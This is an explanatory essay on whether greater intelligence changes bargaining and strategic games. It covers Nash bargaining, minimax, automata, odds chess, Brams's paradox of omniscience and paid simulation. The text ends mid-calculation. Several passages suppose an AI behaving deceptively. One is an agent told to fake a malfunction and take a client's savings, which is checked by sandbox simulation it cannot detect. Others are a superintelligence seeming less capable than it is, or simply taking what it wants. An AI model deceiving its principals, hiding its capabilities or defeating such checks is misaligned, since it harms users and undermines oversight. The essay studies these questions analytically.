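# Does Greater Intelligence Change the Rules of Bargaining and Deception?

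## What would count as a change in the rules?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Economists and political scientists use it to analyse wage talks, auctions, arms races and bluffs. The people who developed it mostly had in mind human players, or firms and governments run by humans. Some researchers now ask what happens to the theory when one party is a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans, or large groups of them, at nearly all cognitive tasks. One camp expects the theory to hold unchanged, only with larger numbers. The other expects that a party with enough foresight, or new ways to commit itself or persuade others, would be playing a different game. Both views can sound right because "the rules" of a game can mean at least four things, and a claim can be true of one but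 false of another.

### The parts of a game

A game in this sense has players, moves open to each of them, and payoffs, which are numbers measuring how much each player wants each possible outcome. A full description also gives the order of the moves and what each player knows when its turn comes. The game form is who can make which moves, in what order, and with what knowledge. The game's parameters are the quantities in it, such as a payoff, the loss from a delay, or the probability of an inspection, and they can change while the game form stays the same. As the encyclopedia article *Game Theory* points out, the order of moves depends on whether a player knows the other's choice when making its own. Two players who choose an hour apart, neither knowing the other's choice, are in the same position as two who choose at once.

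A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. In an equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no one gains by changing strategy alone. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In *Game Theory*'s version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets one unit more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and end up with 1 instead of 2. Making one of them more intelligent does not help, because any player who can read the four payoffs already defects.

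Many games have more than one equilibrium. Suppose two players divide $100 by each secretly naming a whole number of dollars. If the demands total $100 or less, each player gets what it named; otherwise neither gets anything. Every pair of demands that totals exactly $100 is an equilibrium, and there are 101 such pairs, including $99 for one player and $1 for the other. Many people would name $50, but they would be relying on a shared sense of what is obvious or fair, which the game's description doesn't include.

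Players may also have private information, relevant facts that only one party knows, such as the lowest price a seller would take. Following John Harsanyi's work in the 1960s, game theorists model this by assuming that the uninformed player assigns probabilities to the possible facts.

A credible commitment binds a party's future conduct in a way the other party has reason to believe. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000, and a seller who knows it. If the buyer just announces that he won't pay more than $16,000, the seller can ignore him. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than that. Buying at $17,000 would then leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away. A seller who sees this and would rather sell at $16,000 than keep the house has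 to accept $16,000.

### Splitting 100

Now suppose two parties can share 100 units of money if they agree on how to divide it. The disagreement point is what each gets if they fail to agree, and the surplus is the total they can gain beyond that by agreeing. The game of secret demands did not determine the division. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) listed conditions that a settlement between rational parties ought to meet, without modeling the haggling itself, and proved that only one settlement meets them all.

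The conditions are fairly mild. The parties do not pass up a deal that would be better for both. Removing options they would not have chosen does not change their choice. If their positions are identical, they gain the same amount. Nash also treated the scale for measuring each party's satisfaction as arbitrary, so changing the units does not change the deal. These conditions imply that the parties choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point.

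With money the calculation is short. Call the disagreement payoffs d₁ and d₂, and let the first party get x. The solution is the x that makes

(x − d₁) × (100 − x − d₂)

as large as possible. The two factors always add up to the surplus, 100 − d₁ − d₂, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. So each party gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus.

| Without agreement, the stronger and the weaker get | Surplus | Split |
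|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 100 | 50 and 50 |
| 40 and 0 | 60 | 70 and 30 |
| 40 and −20 | 80 | 80 and 20 |

In the second row, the stronger party can make 40 on its own. In the third, it can also impose a loss of 20 on the weaker party, which is a form of leverage. The weaker party then ends up with 20. Without a deal it would have lost 20, so it gains 40 from the deal, as much as the stronger party does.

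The formula is the same in every row, but the third row adds a threat. Nash excluded threats in 1950 by considering only cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to include them. So the step from 70 to 80 requires a new move, a threat to do harm, and the harm enters the formula as a new number. If carrying out the threat would lower the stronger party's own disagreement payoff by c, to 40 − c, its share would be 80 − c/2. The threat therefore improves on 70 only if it would hurt the weaker party more than the stronger one, and only if the weaker party believes it.

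Nash assumed that the parties were "highly rational" and "equal in bargaining skill". The second assumption, which enters through his condition about symmetrical situations, bears directly on unequal intelligence. According to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), economists before Nash tended to attribute the division to a vague "bargaining ability". Nash didn't need this concept, because once his players' preferences and the disagreement point are fixed, nothing else about their psychology affects the division.

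Later theorists reintroduced unequal power as a weight. A party with weight 0.8 gets its disagreement payoff plus 80 percent of the surplus. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) also draws on this version. If that party had nothing to fall back on and no threat to make, it would get 80 of the 100, the same as the stronger party in the third row. Someone who saw only the split could not tell whether the weight or the conditions in the third row had produced it. The weight represents an advantage without specifying its source.

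The effect of a disagreement payoff also depends on when a party can collect it. Binmore and colleagues analyse bargainers who take turns making offers and dislike waiting. Suppose the two are equally patient and very little time passes between offers. If the stronger party receives its 40 as income for as long as there is no agreement, the split is 70 and 30, as before. If it can collect the 40 only by leaving the negotiation for good, the split goes back to 50 and 50, because a threat to give up 50 for 40 is not credible. With an outside offer of 60, the threat to leave would be credible, and that party would get 60. When a party can leave also matters. Avner Shaked studied a version in which a party can leave just after the other side has refused its offer, for example by hanging up the phone. That version has several equilibria, and "this is my final offer" works as a threat in only some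 of them.

### Four things "the rules" can mean

The theorems are the most secure of the four. A theorem is a conditional statement: if the game has a certain form and the players reason in a certain way, then a certain result follows. A superintelligence might make the "if" part untrue of some real negotiation, so that the theorem does not apply there, but it cannot make the inference invalid.

The game form is much easier to alter. If the players in the prisoner's dilemma are computer programs that can read each other's source code before acting, a program can cooperate on condition that the other is built to do the same. Mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium, a result that the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004. The payoffs and the definition of equilibrium stay the same, but the players can now know each other's code and make their actions depend on it.

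Game theory also usually assumes that players are rational, meaning that they maximise their expected payoff, and that this is common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains that players in Harsanyi's kind of model do not even consider the possibility that an opponent might choose irrationally. Epistemic game theory, which studies what players believe about one another, drops that restriction. A superintelligence may fit the textbook model better than a person does, because the model assumes an ideal reasoner. Between unequal parties, the assumption of rationality fails for the weaker one, and the stronger one no longer believes that it faces an equal. Its best response to a player who makes mistakes can be quite different from its best response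 to an ideal reasoner.

The last kind of change is in the parameters. A party that works faster and produces more has a better disagreement payoff, so its share rises from 50 to 70 with nothing else altered. Changes in the parameters can also have larger effects. If the stronger party could make more than 100 alone, every rule would still be in place, but there would be no surplus to bargain over.

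It makes sense to count a move as a change in the game form if nobody could make it before at any price, and as a change in parameters if somebody could and it has only become cheaper. Without this distinction, every invention could count as a change in parameters. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to run a copy or model of the other and learn what it will do before acting. When the price is high enough, nobody pays it, and the game is strategically the same as one without the option. One could therefore list simulation as a move in every game, at a prohibitive price, and describe its arrival as a fall in cost.

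The question for each advantage claimed for a more intelligent party, whether in prediction, commitment, deception, persuasion or self-sufficiency, is which of the four it alters. "More intelligent" can mean reasoning more steps ahead, predicting others better, working faster and getting more done, or knowing more. Extra output changes the parameters. Knowledge that the other side lacks is private information. Prediction reliable enough to stand in for seeing the other's move comes close to changing the order of play. Deeper reasoning may change nothing, as the prisoner's dilemma shows.

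Greater intelligence can be a handicap in bargaining. Schelling denied that greater intelligence, wealth or strength is an advantage in every bargain. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate one, and a threat of mutual destruction does not deter an adversary who is not intelligent enough to understand it.

### The two positions

Kovařík and colleagues give the modest version of the case for continuity. They write that theorems "will not suddenly become false" because the players are AI agents, but they expect theorists to model different settings. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes one such setting, in which players act through programs and have partial information about each other's programs.

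The economist Henry Thompson (2026) goes further in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. He thinks that economics can predict the behaviour of superintelligences "just as it does low intelligences", and he cites as precedent its use to explain cooperation among ants and termites and the division of labour among birds. If the theory works for termites, it requires an agent that responds to incentives but not a humanlike mind. Thompson assumes such an agent in his models of when a superintelligence would trade with humans and when it would steal from them.

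By contrast, Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, resist the idea that economists can model AI agents just by relabeling the humans in their existing models. AI agents that read each other's code would have means of commitment and coordination "unavailable to humans". Agents might also choose what to remember, or change their own preferences during a game because doing so would better serve their original goals. Hadfield and Koh ask, but do not settle, whether such players require new equilibrium concepts. That would be a more fundamental change than adding new moves, because theorists apply the same few concepts to every game. Hadfield and Koh's best-developed example, programs that read each other's code, does not require a new concept because the outcome is an ordinary equilibrium of a game in which the moves are programs. Chosen memories and changing preferences look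 like harder cases, because the usual models fix a player's preferences before play starts and assume the player remembers its own past moves.

Bargaining models take what each party wants as fixed and assume that parties revise their beliefs in response to evidence. Persuasion could also violate these assumptions, if one party could talk another into wanting something else or into believing things without evidence.

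Thompson also presents a bleaker view, in order to argue against it, that a superintelligence would have no interest in cooperating and would simply take what it wanted. This is mostly a claim about parameters. It assumes that humans would have nothing the superintelligence needs and no way to hurt it, and standard game theory can express both. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* reaches a far gloomier conclusion than Thompson's using the same Nash solution as in the table above. The paper notes that nothing in that solution ties the disagreement point to what a party had before the two sides met.

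## How much can a better reasoner win from a weaker one?

In some games, even unlimited intelligence can win only a limited amount. The clearest examples are two-person zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, so the two have nothing to bargain over. Each player has a security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. A smarter opponent cannot lower that level, because the guarantee holds against every strategy the opponent could use.

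In noughts and crosses, either player can force a draw using a method simple enough for a child to learn, so a child who knows it will draw with a superintelligence.

Rock-paper-scissors takes more care, since an opponent who foresees a move can beat it. A player who picks each move with probability 1/3 is equally likely to win, lose or tie against rock, paper or scissors. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, the player's expected score is therefore 0 against any opponent. This holds even if the opponent knows the probabilities, as long as it can't predict the next move, and rolling a die to choose each move is enough to prevent that.

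The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-person zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a number like this 0. Let p stand for the first player's probabilities over its strategies, q for the second player's, and E(p, q) for the first player's expected payoff. The minimax theorem is then

max over p of [min over q of E(p, q)] = min over q of [max over p of E(p, q)] = v

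The left side is the most that the first player can guarantee, and the middle is the lowest payoff to which the second player can limit the first. The two are equal, and game theorists call this shared amount, v, the value of the game. The theorem requires that players can randomize. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who must commit to one move that the opponent can foresee gets −1 instead of 0, so perfect foresight is worth only one point a round.

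The safe strategy can miss gains against an opponent who makes mistakes. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper earns an average of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 point a round, while playing all three moves equally often still earns nothing on average. As *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* points out, minimax play is optimal only if both players are rational. To win more than v, a better reasoner has to find a mistake and exploit it, which usually means giving up the guarantee.

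In larger games the mistakes are easy to find, because hardly anyone knows the safe strategy. In the board game Hex, the first player can always force a win. The game cannot end in a draw, and if the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, since an extra stone never hurts. But this proof doesn't show what the winning moves are. Chess also has a fixed result under perfect play, but nobody knows what it is. So the safe strategy guaranteed by the minimax theorem protects a weaker player only if that player can find it.

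### Guessing what other people will guess

Economists study the effects of limited reasoning with a guessing game. Everyone picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. The target can't be higher than 67, so nobody should pick a number above that. If nobody does, the target can't be higher than about 44, and the same argument applies again. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) count eleven such steps down to the equilibrium at 0.

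People mostly stop much earlier. The usual model is level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps a player takes. A level-0 player picks at random, which averages 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to do that and picks two thirds of 50, or 33. Level 2 picks 22, level 3 picks 15, and so on towards 0.

Picking 0 is a mistake if the other players haven't reasoned that far. Suppose nine players pick 33. If the tenth picks 0, the average is 29.7 and the target is 19.8, so the players at 33 are closer and the perfect reasoner loses to all nine. If the tenth picks 22 instead, the target is about 21 and the tenth player wins. To win, a player must reason exactly one step further than the others, which requires knowing how far they will go. This is consistent with the theory, because 0 is a best response only to players who are also heading for 0. The assumption that all the players are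 rational, and know this about each other, does not hold here.

With two players, the lower number wins, because if they pick a and b, two thirds of the average is (a + b)/3, which is always below the midpoint between them. Picking 0 therefore never does worse than any other choice, whatever the opponent does. Barak and Costa-Gomes gave 72 students in Edinburgh two versions of the two-player game, and only six picked 0 in both. In the three-player version, the students' average choice was 29. Most of these students were studying quantitative subjects, but a better reasoner would still have had many mistakes to exploit in either version.

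The students also played the three-player game against two language models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. They picked lower numbers, 23 on average, and more of them picked 0, partly because they expected the models to reason well. Both models had in fact picked 50. The misjudgment didn't hurt the students' chances of winning, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who pick 50.

Language models have made the same kind of mistake about people. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had models play guessing games against human opponents of varying sophistication. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models expected people to be more logical than they were, and often lost by playing "too smart". *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) found a different weakness in its agents, which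 reasoned at levels 0 to 1, less deeply than human subjects. Newer models may well do better at both, but they would need to be able both to work out the equilibrium and, separately, to judge how far a particular opponent is from it.

### How much smarter is smart enough?

A weaker player may know the theory perfectly but have limited means of carrying it out. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, the economist Elchanan Ben-Porath (1991) worked out how large an opponent's advantage must then be before the opponent gains from it. Two players repeat a zero-sum game for ever, each through an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. The number of states measures how complicated a strategy the player can use. For example, "cooperate until the other side defects, then defect for ever"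 takes two states.

Let the weaker player have n states and the stronger one Q(n), which is at least n. Ben-Porath proved that if

ln Q(n) / n → 0 as n grows,

then the average payoff approaches v, the value of a single round. In the limit the stronger player gains nothing from its extra states. The condition covers any advantage that grows more slowly than exponentially, so n² states are not enough, and neither are n¹⁰.

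The weaker player can defend itself by drawing a list of n moves at random, using the safe probabilities, and building an automaton that repeats the list. The stronger automaton will be in one of its Q(n) states each time the list starts. For any one of those states, the chance that the list does noticeably worse than v is tiny and shrinks exponentially as n grows. The sum of these chances over all Q(n) states is still close to zero unless Q(n) also grows exponentially.

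Once it does, the stronger player can win almost every round. In Ben-Porath's method, it works through a list of all the automata the weaker player might be using. It assumes the opponent is using the first one, plays the best reply to it, and moves on to the next as soon as the opponent does something unexpected. The simplest test is matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. There are n²ⁿ⁺¹ × 2ⁿ possible automata with n states for this game, so the list is very long. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, showed that the stronger player can ignore most of the differences between them, because it doesn't need to know what its opponent would do after a win. About 2ⁿ states, times a polynomial factor, are enough, and a number much smaller than 2ⁿ is not.

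Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found the corresponding threshold for zero-sum games in general. If the weaker player has k states, the stronger one needs roughly sᵏ to do as well as if it saw each move in advance, where s is the number of moves open to whichever player has fewer. In rock-paper-scissors, that means 3ᵏ states, and the weaker player's average payoff falls from 0 to −1. The change is not sudden, since in matching pennies, where the threshold is roughly 2ᵏ, an opponent with 1.999ᵏ states already wins nearly everything. When the paper was written, it was an open problem how much a still smaller opponent could win.

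A player needs little memory to have this many states. If the weaker player has 100 states, 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰, which is also the number of possible states of a notebook with room for 100 bits. Against a list of 100 coin choices, the stronger player therefore needs little more than the ability to write the list down and notice when it repeats, which any cheap computer can do. The defence lasts as long as the random list is too long for the opponent to record, and a player who keeps rolling a fresh die never runs out of new random choices.

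The stronger player also needs time to learn. Neyman and Spencer report that when the weaker player has k states, a sufficiently large opponent gets its full advantage in a finite game if the number of rounds is large compared with k log k. They cite a conjecture that in much shorter games, even an unlimited opponent gains nothing. If the conjecture holds, the weaker player would be safest in a single confrontation, provided that it randomizes well.

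Ben-Porath separates the complexity of a strategy from the difficulty of choosing it, and assumes that players choose perfectly. This assumption favors the weaker player, because a real player with a poor memory may also pick a bad automaton.

### Chess without a rook

Strong chess players are much better at chess than the students were at their game, and handicaps can measure how much a stronger opponent's skill is worth against them. Some developers of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine, run versions that start the game with a piece missing. A side that starts a rook down should lose to correct play, so the human's security level is almost certainly a win, though nobody has proved it.

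Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 such games against club players and masters. The humans each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and they earned prize money for wins and draws. The engine played much faster, running up to 12 games at once on a home computer. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

The humans' average Elo rating was 2166. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76 percent. From the results, the organizers estimate that at this pace a player given an extra rook needs a rating of about 2400, typical of an international master, to break even against the engine. A player given an extra knight needs about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster. Nobody in Jerusalem won with an accuracy below 97 percent, as measured by another engine.

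A handicap helps the human player much less when there is less time to think. In games with three minutes a side and two seconds a move, the rook-odds engine scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports on a larger handicap, in which the engine gives up its queen for a knight. At three minutes plus one second a move, the only titled player with a winning score was Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, who won 20 to 14.

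The engine gets these results by playing for its opponents' mistakes. Minimax reasoning is little help in a lost position, because every move loses against a perfect opponent. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that finding the best moves matters much less in odds chess than keeping up the tension, and that the engine often has to accept an even worse position to get winning chances. In Jerusalem it kept the board complicated until the humans overlooked something. The humans who won simplified into endgames where their extra material decided the game.

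The exact figures are uncertain. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which collects results from online games, says its statistics probably overstate the engine's strength. The Jerusalem games had stricter conditions, but there were few of them, and many of the players were teenagers who were probably stronger than their ratings. Even so, the results show a limit to what skill can do. When the engine started without both knights, it won one game, lost one and drew three against mostly lower-rated players. The organizers estimated that with this handicap it would break even against players rated around 2000, far below a master.

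A large advantage in skill can make up for a large disadvantage in resources, up to a point. How far depends on the opponent and how much time they have, since people with more time get closer to the result they could in theory guarantee. Real conflicts also allow things that chess doesn't, such as bringing in new resources, hiding one's position and talking to the other side's allies.

### Can a machine be superhuman at every game?

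The economist Mehmet Ismail asks whether a machine could be superhuman in games that are not zero-sum, where it's less obvious what winning means. Ismail (2022), in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, presents a theorem that four assumptions cannot all be true together:

- The machine is superhuman. It outperforms the human in some game, meaning that it gets a higher payoff when they play both roles equally often, and the human never outperforms it in any game. In every game it can also get at least what people get on average when they play each other.
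- The human has access to the machine's strategy.
- The human is rational, and so plays a best response to that strategy.
- The human is strategically unpredictable, and can always do something other than what the machine predicts.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue. The total payoff grows each time they continue, but each player does better by stopping just before the other does. These are the payoffs for a game with six decisions:

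| Who stops, and when | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player, decision 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second player, decision 2 | 1 | 4 |
| First player, decision 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Second player, decision 4 | 3 | 6 |
| First player, decision 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Second player, decision 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Nobody | 8 | 7 |

At decision 6, the second player gets 8 by stopping and 7 by continuing. Expecting the second player to stop there, the first player should stop at decision 5 and take 6 instead of 5. The same reasoning, carried back to the first decision, leads to stopping at once, for 2 and 1. In experiments, people nearly always continue at first, and both end up better off.

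A superhuman machine has to do at least as well as they do, so it can't stop at once when it moves first. The human, who has read the machine's plan, stops one decision before the machine would have, or at decision 6 if the machine never stops, and gets 3 more than the machine. When the human moves first, the same approach gets the human 1 more. The human therefore outperforms the machine, which contradicts the assumption that the machine is superhuman.

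This works if the machine follows a fixed plan. The November 2023 version of Ismail's proof is also meant to cover machines that randomize, but it has a gap there, because a player can make the best possible reply and still end up with less than the opponent. Suppose the machine moves second, stops at decision 2 half the time, and otherwise never stops. A human who knows this does best by never stopping, and averages 4.5 to the machine's 5.5. When the machine moves first, it can continue at decision 1, stop at decision 3 with probability 0.78, and otherwise never stop. The human's best reply is to wait until decision 6 to stop, which gives the human an average of 4.10 and the machine 4.22. The machine averages more in both roles, even though the human knows its strategy and replies perfectly. It might still be possible to prove the theorem with some other game, but the centipede game works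 only if the human can foresee the machine's actual moves, including the random ones.

Ismail shows that any three of the four assumptions are consistent with one another, so even where the proof works, it doesn't rule out superhuman agents. He also calls all four purely theoretical. The assumption about access is the least plausible for a superintelligence, because the human would have to be able to read its strategy in every game and work out the best reply. Ismail treats access partly as a goal, and recommends giving selected researchers access to superhuman systems while limiting the data those systems can use to predict people.

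The result also depends on how outperformance is defined. By Ismail's standard, the machine must get more than the human. A machine that moves first and never stops gets 5 while the human gets 8, so it loses. If it stopped at once, it would win with 2 to the human's 1, but 5 is the better outcome for a machine whose goal is to maximize its own payoff.

### Why bargaining leaves more room

In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the players the same payoffs, so they have no reason to struggle over which one to play. Other games, when repeated, can have equilibria with different payoffs. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player can guarantee an average of at least 1 by always defecting. Neyman and Spencer's results for automata extend to games like this one. When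 both automata are large and one is exponentially larger than the other, the set of equilibrium payoffs approaches the set of all feasible average payoffs that give each player at least its guaranteed minimum.

In this game, even a perfect predictor can't lower the weaker player's minimum of 1, since the weaker player can secure it by defecting whatever the other does. The stronger player's own minimum doesn't rise either. But payoffs can be well above these minimums. If both players cooperate in every round, each gets 2. If the stronger player defects in every second round while the weaker one always cooperates, the stronger player averages 2.5 and the weaker one 1. The weaker player goes along with this because any deviation would trigger permanent defection, which also pays 1. The reverse pattern, in which the weaker player averages 2.5, is also an equilibrium. The theorem gives the full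 range of equilibrium payoffs but not which of them the players will reach.

The game of secret demands for $100 gives a stronger player even more room to gain, because the security level is zero. If one player demands the full $100, the other can get nothing. The chess engine has to wait for a blunder, but a stronger player in this game only has to make the other side expect a demand of $99. A player who is sure of that demand does best to ask for $1, so asking for so little isn't a mistake in reasoning.

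## Does predicting the other side always help?

In the game of secret demands, foresight can also hurt the stronger player. Suppose the stronger player can foresee what the weaker player will ask for, and the weaker player knows this. The weaker player can then ask for $99 of the $100, and the stronger player has to settle for $1.

Whether prediction helps depends on the game and on whether the opponent knows they are being predicted. It helps in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who foresees the other's move wins every round.

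### The paradox of omniscience

In *Superior Beings* (2007, first published in 1983), the political scientist Steven Brams asks how people could tell whether they were dealing with a being who had supernatural powers. One of these powers is omniscience, here meaning the ability to predict an opponent's choice. Brams found that this ability can be a handicap, which he called the paradox of omniscience.

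His main example is Chicken. Two drivers race towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. Brams (2001), in *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis*, ranks the outcomes for each driver from 4, the best, down to 1, the worst. In this table one of the drivers is a predictor, whose payoff comes first:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
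| Predictor swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Predictor goes straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Without prediction, the game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and the payoffs don't determine which driver swerves. Now suppose one driver can predict the other's choice, and both know this. If the other driver swerves, the predictor will go straight, and the other driver gets 2. If the other driver goes straight, the predictor will swerve to get 2 instead of 1, and the other driver gets 4. So the other driver goes straight, and the predictor has to swerve.

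The other driver needs no special ability for this and only has to know about the predictor's. Foresight would be an advantage if it were secret. Suppose the ranks are actual payoffs and each driver would otherwise swerve half the time, which is also an equilibrium. Each then averages 2.5. A driver who secretly foresees the other's choices gets 4 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 3. Once the other driver finds out, the predictor gets 2 every time.

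A perfect predictor is in the same position as a player who moves second after seeing the first move. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) note in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that seeing the first move hurts the second player in games that favour whoever goes first.

Few simple games have this problem. If two players have two choices each and rank the four possible outcomes without ties, they could be playing any of 78 games. The textbook chapter *Theory of Moves* explains that this count treats games as the same if they differ only in how the players or choices are labelled. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams finds the paradox in six of the 78, including Chicken. All six have two equilibria, and the players disagree about which is better. If one player can foresee the other's choice, the other player gets the equilibrium they prefer.

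In two further games, the predictor gets its third-best outcome and the opponent its second-best, although another outcome would be better for both. They can't reach it because a predictor who foresaw the opponent heading there would switch to a reply that was even better for itself and worse for the opponent. Brams also studied other kinds of superiority, such as being able to keep changing course after the opponent has to stop. In 31 of the 57 games in which the players have different favorite outcomes, none of these powers made any difference. Brams concludes that in such games powerlessness is "more the rule than the exception" for a superior being.

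He avoids the paradox by changing the rules of the game. In his theory of moves, the players start at one of the four outcomes and take turns deciding whether to switch, looking ahead to where the switching would end. Only the final outcome counts. Suppose both drivers are swerving, for 3 each. Going straight would get the predictor 4 if play stopped there. But the other driver would then go straight too, leaving both at 1, and the predictor would have to swerve again and settle for 2. The predictor foresees this and keeps swerving, and the other driver does the same for the same reason.

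This can work in a standoff that develops slowly, such as the Cuban missile crisis, in which the two governments responded to each other over thirteen days. It can't work if each side chooses only once, or if the players can't back out of the worst outcome, such as a real crash. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues against Brams that the paradox has no resolution in normal games. That seems right, because the theory of moves gives both players extra moves and so resolves the paradox only for a different game.

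### Ignoring what one knows

Extra knowledge can't hurt someone who has no opponent because, as Game Theory 101 explains, a person deciding alone can ignore any information that doesn't help. A highly intelligent player could apparently do the same in Chicken, by not predicting the other driver's move or by going straight regardless of the prediction.

But the other driver has to believe this. Suppose the predictor announces that it will go straight whatever it foresees, and the other driver thinks there is a probability b that it will swerve after all to avoid a crash. Going straight then gives the other driver 4 with probability b and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3b, while swerving gives 2. The other driver therefore goes straight if b is more than 1/3, so the announcement works only if it seems at least two-thirds likely to be true. There is good reason to doubt it, because a predictor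 who sees that the other driver is going straight does better by swerving, and so would be tempted to break its word. A driver who plainly couldn't see the other car would face no such temptation.

A worse crash makes the announcement easier to believe in practice. If crashing were worth −100 instead of 1, the other driver would have to be about 98 percent sure that the predictor would swerve before going straight, so even slight doubt would protect the predictor. With milder stakes, the predictor needs some way to commit itself, which foresight alone doesn't provide.

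Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, shows that when only one player becomes better informed, that player can't end up worse off if the situations with and without the information are treated as parts of a single larger game. Neyman argues that they should be treated this way, whereas the usual claim that more information can hurt compares the equilibria of two different games, one with the information and one without. In Chicken, foresight can hurt a driver only through the other driver's response to it.

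So the paradox depends on a reputation for knowledge. This makes it more relevant to a superintelligence, which might find it hard to hide how well it predicts people. The superintelligence could still benefit from keeping particular predictions secret, or from seeming less capable than it is.

### An adviser who makes things worse

A player can also lose by having someone else who knows too much on its side. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give an example with a defender, an attacker and a helpful AI adviser. Some hidden fact is equally likely to be A or B. The defender can guess which it is, or decline to guess. At the same time, the attacker chooses between two attacks, L and R. The defender's payoff comes first:

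| | Attack L | Attack R |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses right | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Defender guesses wrong | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without an adviser, the defender would guess wrong half the time. Guessing would average −4 against L and −3 against R, so the defender declines. The attacker expects this and chooses R, and the defender gets 3.

Now suppose that an AI can identify the right guess and tell the defender privately. Whichever attack comes, a right guess gives the defender 1 more than declining does, so a helpful adviser will always reveal the answer. The attacker knows this and switches to L. The defender now gets 2 instead of 3, while the attacker gets 1 in both cases, so neither side gains from the advice. The defender can't fix this by ignoring the adviser, because declining to guess against L gives the defender only 1.

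The harm can be much greater when the advice is public. In another of their examples, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the attacker doesn't know which, it launches a minor attack and the defender gets 2. An adviser who can prove that a strong defender is strong will do so, because the attacker then stays away and the defender gets 3. But the attacker can now infer from silence that the defender is weak, and it responds with a major attack, which leaves the weak defender with −10. On average the defender gets −3.5. Both examples would turn out as they would without an adviser if the adviser could commit in advance to saying nothing, but once it has seen a strong defender, it has every reason to speak.

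None of this can happen to a privately informed player in a zero-sum game. The player can still use every strategy it had before, so the payoff it can guarantee itself can't fall, and in equilibrium it gets exactly that payoff. Mattsson and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a treasure that is equally likely to be in either of two places. Two players each search one place and share the treasure if they both find it. If neither knows where it is, each gets half of it on average. If only one knows, that player gets three quarters on average, and the other can only guess.

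### Paying to look

Prediction usually takes resources, and players can decide whether it is worth them. Kovařík and colleagues study paid simulation, and their main example is about trust. Alice has $100,000 in savings that earn no interest. A company, Bobble, offers her an AI agent to manage the money. If the agent cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split equally. But Bobble could instead have told the agent to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000.

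Alice loses on average by trusting the agent if it is more than 20 percent likely to defect. Since Bobble would gain far more by stealing than by cooperating, Alice refuses the offer, and neither gains anything.

Bobble then shares some of the agent's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the agent in a sandbox (a closed test environment) and find out what it will do. The agent can't tell whether it is being tested, or at least can't react to it.

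It might seem that Alice should now check every time and that Bobble should always cooperate. But if Bobble always cooperated, checking would be a waste of $7,000, so Alice would stop. If she stopped, Bobble would steal. In the cooperative equilibrium, both sides therefore act somewhat unpredictably. Let d be the probability that the agent defects. In thousands of dollars, Alice's average gains are

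25(1 − d) − 100d if she trusts the agent without checking,

25(1 − d) − 7 if she simulates it first.

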